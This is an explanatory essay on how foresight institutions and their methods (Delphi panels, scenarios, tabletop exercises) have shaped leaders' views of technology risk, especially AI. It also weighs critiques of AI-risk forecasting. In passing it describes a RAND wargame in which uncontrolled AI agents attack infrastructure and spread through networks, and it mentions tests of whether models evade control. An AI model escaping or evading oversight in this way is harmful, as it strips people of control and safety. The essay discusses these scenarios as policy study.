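# How Futurist and Foresight Institutions Have Shaped Leaders' Beliefs About Technology Risk

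## What foresight institutions do and how their ideas reach leaders

A foresight institution is an organisation whose regular work is to study possible futures for leaders, meaning senior officials, legislators and company executives whose beliefs can change policy or investment. Some are research institutes funded by government contracts, and others are consultancies, charities or offices inside a ministry. Much of their work since the 1940s has concerned technology risk, the chance that a technology causes serious harm through accident, misuse, rivalry or loss of control. They studied nuclear weapons first, then computers and industrial growth, and in the 2020s artificial intelligence (AI). People disagree about whether this advice helps leaders judge such dangers better.

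### The family line

Most of these organisations descend from RAND, which grew out of a project that the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company began in 1946. Bradfield (2012) traces this lineage in *Scenario success criteria*, a doctoral thesis on planning. Herman Kahn, who wrote scenarios of accidental nuclear war at RAND, left in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, where he applied the technique to society at large. Olaf Helmer, who developed the Delphi method at RAND, co-founded a forecasting group in 1968, according to the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*. The research institute SRI turned scenarios into a service for business, and its *Scenario planning* lists Shell, ARCO and DuPont among the users. At Shell, the planner Pierre Wack, who knew Kahn's work, tried scenarios in France before headquarters adopted them in the early 1970s. Peter Schwartz worked at SRI,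 ran scenario planning at Shell from 1982 to 1986, and founded the consultancy Global Business Network (GBN) with four partners in 1987. The Club of Rome is connected to RAND through *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Bradfield counts among the replies that Kahn's forecasts provoked. The newest organisations forecast advanced AI, and the best known of them is the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. RAND itself now has a centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.

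### Four methods

#### The Delphi method

In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) argued for replacing committee meetings with a series of anonymous questionnaires, because committees of experts tend to follow their loudest or most senior member and people dislike publicly retracting what they have said in public. Such a questionnaire might ask five experts when driverless lorries will carry half of a country's road freight.

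| Round | The five answers | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030, 2034, 2040, 2055, 2090 | 2040 | 2034 to 2055 |
| 2 | 2030, 2034, 2040, 2048, 2060 | 2040 | 2034 to 2048 |
| 3 | 2030, 2033, 2036, 2042, 2060 | 2036 | 2033 to 2042 |
| 4 | 2030, 2034, 2036, 2040, 2058 | 2036 | 2034 to 2040 |

After round one, the organiser sends everyone the median and the quartiles, the two dates that enclose the middle half of the answers. The experts answer again, and anyone still outside that range must write down why. The expert who said 2090 had little more than a hunch and moves to 2060, citing insurers. The expert who said 2030 keeps that date because trial lorries already run between two depots. In round three, all five experts read both reasons, and those still outside the range explain why the opposing argument doesn't persuade them. In round four, the organiser circulates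 these rebuttals and collects the final answers, and their median is the group's forecast.

Helmer's example, from RAND's 1964 forecasting study, was a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test. The panel's first estimates of when such a machine would exist ran as late as 2100, and the median of its final estimates was 1990.

Helmer presumed that good arguments narrowed the range of answers, but he also noticed that having to justify an extreme answer pushed people without strong convictions towards the median. A leader who sees only the last row of the table cannot tell how much of the agreement came from evidence and how much from people avoiding having to write a justification. Sometimes a panel splits into two camps instead, which Helmer also considered useful because it reveals the reasoning behind each position.

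#### The scenario

A scenario is a story of one possible future, written to prepare people for it and not necessarily to predict it. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes the most common method. A group of at least eight to twelve people starts with a list of ten or more important and highly uncertain developments. They pick two that are independent, draw them as crossed axes and describe life in each of the four quadrants. They then name the four worlds without favouring one, compare them and write them up.

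A labour ministry, for example, might build four scenarios by combining the speed of AI adoption (fast or slow) with control of the technology (many firms or a few). If adoption is fast and many firms control the technology, small businesses automate their own paperwork and clerks change jobs within a few years. If adoption is fast and only a few firms control it, those firms sell finished services and the clerks' employers close. The two slow scenarios allow more time to adjust, but small firms fall behind in one of them. The ministry then tests a policy against all four scenarios, which GO-Science calls stress-testing. A retraining grant that employers administer works tolerably in three scenarios but fails in the one where the employers have closed, so the ministry pays the grant directly to workers.

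The choice of axes limits which futures the scenarios can describe. A guide from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) gives the pace of AI adoption as a sample axis, running from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption", which leaves out adoption that is rapid and uneven. The two-by-two grid is also only one of more than two dozen scenario methods. Bishop and colleagues (2007), in *The Current state of scenario development*, regretted that the Shell and GBN method was so dominant that most practitioners knew no other.

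The British government has used a larger design for AI. Its first set of scenarios, which officials began in 2023, started from five uncertainties with two extremes each, giving 32 combinations. The team threw out the incoherent ones, kept 13, and had experts vote for the five that were most varied and informative. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that set and adds a sixth uncertainty, job losses. Its five futures run from a slowdown in AI progress to a "Take-Off" in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. GO-Science assigns no likelihoods to them, so a minister who reads five stories of similar length could easily treat them as equally probable.

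#### The computer model of interacting trends

A simple forecast extends a single trend, while a model of interacting trends also calculates how they affect one another. For example, a region's data centres might need 50 units of electricity, with demand growing by 20 per cent a year, while the grid can supply 100 units and adds 5 a year. Extended alone, demand reaches about 310 units in year ten. In the model, demand reaches the limit of supply in year six and can then grow only as fast as the grid, so it reaches only 150 units in year ten. The modeller can also test a remedy, such as doubling the rate of construction to 10 units a year. This delays the shortage by only one year, because compound growth soon overtakes steady additions. *The Limits to Growth* applied this kind of reasoning to the whole world.

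In cross-impact analysis, which Helmer and his colleague Theodore Gordon devised in 1966, experts estimate how far one event changes the probability of another. Suppose a new power line has a 60 per cent chance of approval, and a large data centre has a 70 per cent chance of opening if the line goes ahead and 10 per cent if it does not. The overall chance that the data centre opens is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. If a minister can raise the line's chance of approval to 80 per cent, the data centre's chance rises to 0.58. Although the arithmetic is exact, every input is somebody's opinion. Helmer said that intuition enters formal models in general through the assumptions, the range of application and the interpretation of the output.

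#### The tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers in a simulated crisis and debate how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's version for AGI, which lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play members of the committee of cabinet-level officials that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future.

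In the first turn of one such game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The players debate what to recommend. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks. Players found that their best responses were incompatible, because they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation around Taiwan if China was behind the attack but needed China's help at once if a rogue AI was. Afterward, they asked for faster ways to trace an attack, tougher infrastructure and a plan written in advance.

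Such a game can show what a government would lack in a crisis, but not how likely the crisis is, because the designers choose its cause beforehand. Smith and colleagues write that they deliberately leaned towards loss of control. Players may still think the crisis more likely after spending two hours in a vivid story.

### Three channels to leaders

Documents reach the most people. GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used its first AI scenarios to test policies, and it wants the 2026 set to become a shared baseline. Such papers also include estimates from smaller groups. The 2026 scenarios cite METR, a group that evaluates AI models. According to its figures, the software tasks that leading models complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Officials who have never heard of METR can therefore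 come across its figures in a government document. Documents can also reach leaders directly. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 podcast, say US Vice President JD Vance is among the millions of readers of *AI 2027*.

People carry ideas when they change jobs. Charles Hitch, who had headed RAND's economics division, brought RAND's style of programme budgeting to the US Defense Department when he became its comptroller in 1961. Helmer noted a few years later that President Johnson had ordered the other federal departments to adopt it. In business, Schwartz went from GBN to the software company Salesforce in 2011 as head of strategic planning. This channel is the hardest to trace because people who have absorbed a way of thinking don't need to cite a report. People also bring government experience to foresight institutions, as when former deputy secretaries played in RAND's AGI games.

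Exercises and private meetings reach few people but hold their attention for hours. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. Sytsma and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, draw on 26 games about economic disruption that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026 for people from government, business and civil society. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of another game, Intelligence Rising, played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that the odds of an invasion of Taiwan had risen. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in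 Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reported that the leading AI laboratories also hold war games.

Whether such events give access to people in power depends on who attends. Seventeen of the 50 participants in the four games that Smith and colleagues describe were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and similar organisations.

The channels also influence one another. Shamir and colleagues based their exercise on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The AI Futures Project drew on tabletop exercises and talks with policymakers for *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work). In the post announcing it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

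### What counts as influence

Open advocacy of that kind has a long history in the field. Andersson, in *The Future of the World*, a history of futurology, finds nuclear scientists, Cold War strategists and peace activists among its founders, and treats their methods as tools for changing the world as well as for describing it. Wanting to influence leaders is easily shown. To establish that an institution succeeded, four things have to be true:

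1. The leader met the idea, by reading it, hearing it or playing it out.
2. The leader's belief changed afterwards.
3. Events alone would not have produced the same change.
4. A decision followed from the new belief.

Shell is the usual success story. According to Bradfield, its planners presented scenarios to senior management in 1972 that identified a coming oil scarcity and a sharp price rise, and the price shock came in 1973. That meets the first condition. The third is much harder to show, because the shock itself convinced oil executives everywhere that such shocks could happen. A convincing case would need a record of what Shell's managers thought before the shock, or evidence that they acted earlier than rivals who had no scenarios. Bradfield writes that the technique is "reputed" to have lifted Shell to second place among the oil companies, but he found few empirical studies that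 test such claims.

Selection makes the second condition harder to judge. RAND invited some policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI, so players who were worried at the end of a game may have been worried before it began. Better evidence would be a dated memo, or a leader's use of a figure or an assumption that could have come from only one source. GO-Science concedes in its manual that proof after the event "will be hard", because the benefit is often that somebody quietly dropped a bad idea.

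### What better judgment means

An institution's influence can make a leader's judgment better or worse. There are three separate standards for "better," and an institution can meet one while failing the others.

One standard for judging a leader's beliefs is accuracy. The leader's probabilities should match what happens, so that about twenty of every hundred events given a 20 per cent chance occur. Forecasters call this calibration. This standard suits a Delphi panel or any forecast with a date, but it cannot apply to scenarios without likelihoods.

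Leaders also need to pay attention to the right risks. A minister may judge the likelihood of many dangers sensibly and still spend meetings on the wrong ones. A warning that gets the date wrong can still do good if it gets a neglected danger onto the agenda, while an accurate forecast about a minor danger can do harm by taking time away from more serious ones.

The last is whether decisions hold up if the forecast fails. Suppose a government can put its whole emergency budget into one predicted danger, for a benefit of 10 if the prediction is right and a loss of 20 if it is wrong, or can spread the money, for a benefit of 6 if the prediction is right and 2 if it is wrong. With p as the chance that the prediction is right, concentrating the money has the higher expected benefit only if 10p − 20(1 − p) is greater than 6p + 2(1 − p). That requires p above about 0.85, and few forecasts about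 new technology deserve that much trust. RAND lists Robust Decision Making, which uses computers to look for plans that perform acceptably across many futures, among its newer inventions. The players in the Los Angeles game tried to do the same by hand when they listed "no-regret" steps, such as stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure, that made sense whoever was behind the attack.

### Three views of the record

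On the early-warning view, these institutions made leaders see technological dangers sooner than events would have, in time to prepare. On the distortion view, they exaggerated some dangers and narrowed attention to the few that make a good story. On a third view, they mainly served interests already in power by giving governments, companies and funders a picture of the future that justified what those groups already wanted to do.

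## The view that they gave leaders early warning

### Every long-range plan already contains a forecast

The early-warning view starts from the fact that governments order weapons, rebuild cities and plan schools decades ahead, and each of these decisions depends on some idea of the future. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used this fact to justify the RAND exercise that produced the estimate about the high-IQ machine. They wrote that people predict the next day or next year's budget well enough to run their lives by it, and that extending current trends usually gives fairly reliable results for five to ten years ahead. Beyond that, planners have to rely more and more on intuition, but they still plan. Since nobody can avoid intuitive forecasting, Gordon and Helmer concluded, planners should gather intuitive forecasts systematically from experts, and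 even a slight gain in reliability would be worth having. They expected the benefit to grow each decade because new technology was taking hold ever faster.

A transport ministry that approves a motorway meant to last thirty years without mentioning driverless lorries has in effect assumed that they won't change traffic much. Nobody can criticise that assumption because it isn't written down. If an official writes that freight traffic will grow by 1 per cent a year until 2055, economists can dispute the figure and later ministers can check it.

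Gordon and Helmer listed the objections to their method themselves. Forecasts of this kind are unreliable, ambiguous questions distort the answers, and it is hard to tell how expert a panelist is. A forecast can also bring about or prevent what it describes, because people act on it. They admitted too that a panel cannot foresee truly unexpected breakthroughs. They replied that planners should compare the method with the alternatives, and that unsystematic guessing generally suffers more from the same faults.

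This reply works if the planner would otherwise guess. It is weaker if the planner would otherwise admit to not knowing and keep several options open, because an expert median might tempt that planner to commit to one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a similar complaint about estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk, it may be too late to act, but they object to "pseudo-quantification", in which a number makes speculation look like measurement. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path, but somebody who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent has no earlier AI catastrophes on which to base the figure.

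Defenders of numerical probabilities reply that vague words are worse. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into broad categories that match common verbal expressions, including some recommended to intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions had carried information. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus adds, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that stated probabilities let others track who keeps getting AI progress right. Both arguments depend on questions that eventually have an answer, so they support forecasting intermediate steps, such as whether an AI model will pass a given test by a given date, much better than they support putting a number on the catastrophe itself.

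### Why a warning can be worth giving at low odds

Suppose a danger has a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and a precaution costs 10. If the precaution would prevent the entire loss, it saves 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 on average, so a government should buy it even though the danger will probably never happen. If it would prevent only a quarter of the loss, it saves 0.02 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 5 on average, which is 5 less than it costs. The table gives the average gain or loss, after paying for the precaution, for other combinations.

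| Chance of the danger | Precaution averts all of the loss | Averts half | Averts a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −5 | −7.5 |
| 2% | +10 | 0 | −5 |
| 4% | +30 | +10 | 0 |

Halving the effectiveness of a precaution weakens the case for it exactly as much as halving the probability of the danger. Leaders therefore need evidence that the precaution works as much as they need the odds, and a warning that gives only the odds is incomplete. The table also bears on the dispute about precision. A minister who hears only that a danger is "very unlikely" cannot tell which row of the table applies, but if nobody can tell 1 per cent from 4 per cent, the calculation often can't show whether the precaution is worthwhile.

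Even a sound warning of this kind will usually look mistaken afterwards. A government that buys fully effective precautions against ten independent dangers, each with the odds above, spends 100 to save an expected 200. But there is an 82 per cent chance (0.98 to the tenth power) that none of the ten would have happened even without the precautions, and critics will then say the government wasted 100.

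*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found across ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large dangers because they expect to be blamed if nothing happens. In one study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a deadly new virus. Those who had to warn under their own names rated their willingness to do so at 4.56 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.25 for those who could stay anonymous. The difference is modest and the situation was imaginary, but elected local officials in the United States were also more inclined towards anonymity when the danger was unlikely and severe. This gives the early-warning view an argument for permanent institutions, because an organisation that routinely lists improbable dangers probably risks less by naming one than an official does.

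The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which covers radiation, asbestos and the ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, adds a reason to expect leaders to act too late without such help. It observes that the costs of prevention are tangible, usually come soon and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing tend to come later and spread more widely.

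### When the alarms keep coming to nothing

When an institution warns of many unlikely dangers, many of them will never occur, and leaders may stop listening. Woods (2022), in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, blames the audience. The boy gives the odds correctly, but the villagers hear a certainty, dismiss him when no wolf appears, and have dropped their precautions by the time one does. If each warning covers one night, the chance that a wolf has come passes 50% only on the fourteenth night.

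Research on natural hazards partly supports this defence. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) reports that false alarms generally don't stop people from responding properly, provided they understand the basis for the warning. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) reports the same for a single false alarm that is explained, but adds that people act on warnings less over time when a hazard has a high rate of false alarms. In the United States between 1986 and 2004, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm rate for tornadoes was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected tornado deaths.

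Warnings seem to work better when they state the odds. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people trust and follow winter weather warnings more when these include a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Whether this applies to technology is less clear, because people hear weather warnings every season and can learn how often they come true, while a minister may hear only a handful of warnings about a given technology in a career.

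Supporters of precaution also doubt that false alarms are common. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of needless health and environmental regulation and confirmed only four: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science remained unsettled.

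Their definition partly explains this result. A case counted only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and scientists later became highly confident that it did not exist. This excluded alarms that never led to regulation, although these can still use up a leader's time and trust. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real. Four is therefore better read as a minimum. In one of the four cases, the swine flu measures wasted money, led to some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks.

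### Writing the story out

An abstract policy can sound sensible because nobody has asked what would happen after a government adopted it. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, proposed a test in which a policy's supporter tries to write a plausible story where the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company in the story is already doing what best serves its interests.

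One of the group's examples is retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. The idea sounds reasonable because earlier automation created new kinds of work. A writer who sets the story in a world with AGI has to say which jobs these workers move into, whether there are enough of those jobs, and how soon AI can do them too.

Legal liability for AI developers fails the test for a different reason. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading American company has an AI that it cannot be sure is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company must either continue and risk losing control of the AI or stop and give up its lead. A liability law does little to change that choice. The group grants that liability might still help against misuse, and considers the test most useful for "grand plan" proposals.

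The best evidence for the method is a change the group made to its own plan. While drafting the scenario that became *AI 2040*, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform human programmers. It then realized that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and moved verification up its list of present-day priorities. This account comes from the group itself, and a careful reader of an ordinary policy paper might have noticed the same gap.

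Detail also lets outsiders find what the writers missed. When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* after about a year's work, one reader objected that it never considered the US government taking over the AI companies. Another reader had earlier complained that a test based on incentives would mislead because governments often act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project replied that the test is a sanity check, and that a plan that needs a major power to act against its interests should explain why it would.

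### The pull of a vivid story

Adding steps to a story can make it more convincing, but also makes it less likely. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the chance of the whole plot happening is about 11 per cent. Readers do not see that figure, because a narrative follows one path and its writer cannot easily give odds for each step. The AI Futures Project concedes this, and says that anchoring on one scenario may be the biggest risk of writing one.

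In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) argued that writing out a whole scenario made them notice new questions and would let others judge later who had been right. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. The title gave only the most likely year. Both estimates can be true, because a forecast can peak in one year and still place most of its probability in later years.

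One remedy is to write several stories. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that works mainly with European institutions, present five scenarios for policymakers. These are Plateau (AI progress slows), Big AI (a few firms dominate), Arms Race (the US and China compete), Diplomacy (an incident leads to international cooperation) and Takeoff (AI automates its own development). Each has two endings. The team narrowed 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. It discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the drafts using comments from 20 experts.

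The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, published in April 2026, then used the scenarios to test policy options for Europe. Evaluators rated more than forty options and kept twenty that performed well in all five scenarios. One was to hire AI specialists into government at close to industry pay. A leader can adopt such a measure without believing any of the scenarios, which is the strongest reply to the worry about vividness.

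The strength of this reply depends on which scenarios were chosen. In its account of the method, the Centre for Future Generations explains that it left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable AI models spread without large-scale misuse. It chose to focus on misuse because that was more relevant to policy, not because the harmless version was unlikely. Scenarios chosen this way cannot support the headline of its press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. The ratings were also the evaluators' judgments, so "performed well" means they expected a policy to do well.

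Like the British set, the Centre's scenarios have no likelihoods assigned to them. GO-Science argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. This is hard to reconcile with the case for low-odds warnings, which requires a probability to judge whether a precaution is worth taking. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre asks governments to use scenario exercises alongside specific, quantified projections, which would at least combine the two approaches.

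The Centre wrote in a funding appeal, *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, that its scenarios had already influenced the thinking of officials at the OECD, the European Commission and national governments. In its July 2026 report to the funder, it described briefings and workshops with such officials but named no decision that changed as a result.

### What the record should show

If the early-warning view is right, leaders who dealt with foresight institutions should have acted before events forced them to. Games and scenarios should also have changed actual plans, for example by revealing a missing technology that a government then paid to develop.

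For this view to be right, the forecasts need only have been better than what officials would otherwise have assumed. We would expect that most dangers forecasters called unlikely never happened, and that leaders kept listening anyway, at least where the forecasters had stated the odds. The view would be hard to defend if leaders' concern rose only after accidents and crises, or if the institutions had often been confident about disasters that never came.

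A successful warning can be hard to recognise, because a precaution that works makes the danger look imaginary. But supporters can count a disaster that didn't happen as a success only if they can name the precaution and explain how it could have prevented the harm.

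## The view that they exaggerate danger and narrow attention

Supporters of the distortion view argue that the warnings themselves misled leaders. They say the people who forecast advanced AI overestimate the probability of catastrophe, worry about the wrong kind of harm, and are too closed a group. Each criticism can be true without the others. For example, a minister who takes the risk of human extinction seriously may still want outsiders to check the experts' reasoning.

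### The probability

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 the most elaborate attempt to estimate the danger. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert estimated a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events) estimated 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the participants' written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative model behind it.

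A good track record can't show whose estimate of a very rare event to trust, because scoring rules barely penalise forecasters for exaggerating the probability of such events. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecaster who gives 1 per cent to a one-in-a-million event that doesn't happen loses only 0.01² = 0.0001 points. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. The Brier score would need something like a trillion forecasts to show reliably which of them was better.

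They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would expose a bias shared by election forecasters, but nothing comparable corrects estimates of extinction risk.

Most of this shows that the estimates are unreliable, not that they are too high. One reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development would increase it. They answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the numbers. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

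Waiting won't settle the matter soon either. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and an optimist puts it at 0.01 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent likely if the pessimist were right and 99.9 per cent likely if the optimist were, so that outcome would barely help leaders decide between the two estimates. They would learn more from tests of whether advanced models try to evade control and whether ordinary safeguards stop them.

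### The kind of harm

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American documents that both promise safe AI. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) calls for independent audits and protection against discrimination. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, was mainly about AI models that could cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. A hiring program that turns down qualified women could satisfy the bill but not the Blueprint. Wang objects that a law written to protect all of humanity does not address who is already being hurt. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a similar point at a 2023 summit on AI safety when she asked whether the threat was not "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs.

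In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examine how pictures of the future limit what governments consider. They compare one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence to destroy humanity unless governments stop it. The investor Marc Andreessen, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, celebrates faster technological development as the solution to every material problem. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities, and wants those communities to be able to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev ask what future each text describes, whose values count, what part science plays and how much people can still change.

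Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three camps describe a future that is nearly fixed unless society adopts their own remedy, which is a global "off switch" for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and community-led research for DAIR. A government that accepts any of these stories has little reason to try small measures and revise them. So any narrowing of attention is not limited to people who fear extinction. But Oldenburg and Papyshev chose texts that read like manifestos, which usually sound certain.

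Oldenburg and Papyshev's examples from policy are mixed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which treats a model's size as a measure of its danger and doesn't account for how people use it. But Britain's AI Security Institute studies bias and misuse as well as loss of control. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers.

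These critics would prefer governments to record the harms that AI actually causes, compensate the victims and adjust the rules through pilot programmes. One objection is that evidence of an extinction risk may come too late. The critics reply that most AI failures so far have been observable and that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island, but they leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds for AI.

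To prove this charge, critics would need to show that the warnings drew money, staff or legislation away from present harms. They would also need a reason to think that the neglected harms were worse. Two documents that define safety differently don't show such a shift, since a government can act on both definitions.

### A technology like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean something like electricity, which changed society profoundly but over decades, while people stayed in charge of it. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

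Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that forecasters tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Suppose a new model reads medical scans as well as a radiologist. A company still has to build a reliable product, hospitals have to buy it and train their staff, and regulators and insurers have to settle who is liable for mistakes. A more capable model speeds up some of this, but not the legal work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to shape them.

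They recommend policies that build resilience, the capacity to absorb unexpected harm and adapt. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. For example, a government that confined advanced AI to a few licensed firms might worsen inequality, one of the harms they do expect.

This argument is incomplete because Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to the others. The case for burdensome precautions depends on outcomes far from the median, so a leader could agree with them about the most likely future and still want protection against a worse one. Resilience is sensible protection against many dangers, but it would help little against one that allowed no recovery.

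The position has also shifted on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to this, and that limits outside the AI would hold even if it happened. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. Narayanan went further in a note on figures that the AI company Anthropic published about its own automation, writing that human control could break down if AI development became a closed loop with no people in it, and that this loop would be a better target for regulation than thresholds of computing power. Narayanan still expects people to remain a necessary part of the process, but the framework, which had located risk in deployment,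 now includes a serious danger during development.

### The closed circle

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, studied how people who work on AI safety come to believe what they believe. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they trace the field's origins in existential-risk research and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Their material is what the community itself produces, and their method is to describe its "epistemic culture", the shared habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They identify four mechanisms:

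- **Online community-building.** Web forums and career advisers give newcomers things to read, people to meet and jobs to apply for. The study begins with an imagined student who joins a reading group, follows forum debates about AI and humanity's future, and ends up building language models at a technology company.
- **Forecasting.** Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, and how dangerous it will be, help members decide what is urgent.
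- **Research papers.** These turn a moral worry into technical problems. Members often share them on the same forums, among readers who already accept the premises.
- **Prize competitions.** A funder picks a question and pays for good answers, which draws new people towards the problems that the funder considers important.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the four reinforce one another, and that members then carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. In the UCLA DataX interview *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field, and worries that readers will mistake that group's views for a consensus.

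The study explains how a belief spreads, which doesn't show whether the belief is true. Most successful fields recruit students, publish papers and offer prizes. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine rival communities in depth, so they can't show that this one is unusually closed. The critics are also connected to one another. Narayanan directs the Princeton centre where Ahmed and colleagues worked, and he and Kapoor recommend the study to their readers.

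Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives more direct evidence. (The publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the research it describes.) Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have friends, partners and former colleagues at organisations they assess or receive funding from. They often skip peer review because it takes months, and some publish first on the forum LessWrong. To join a more selective forum for alignment research (making AI act on human values), people must earn existing members' trust; working in the field is not enough. Language researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the charge, because it shows outsiders catching a mistake that insiders missed, but it concerns research technique rather than the chance of a catastrophe.

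Secrecy can also bias research towards optimism. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would become than for discussion of its downsides. Ordinary academic publishing may not correct this bias. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the editors of the journal issue on AI and power that examined the culture of AI safety. They believe that a few wealthy industrialists constrain what mainstream computer science publications can print.

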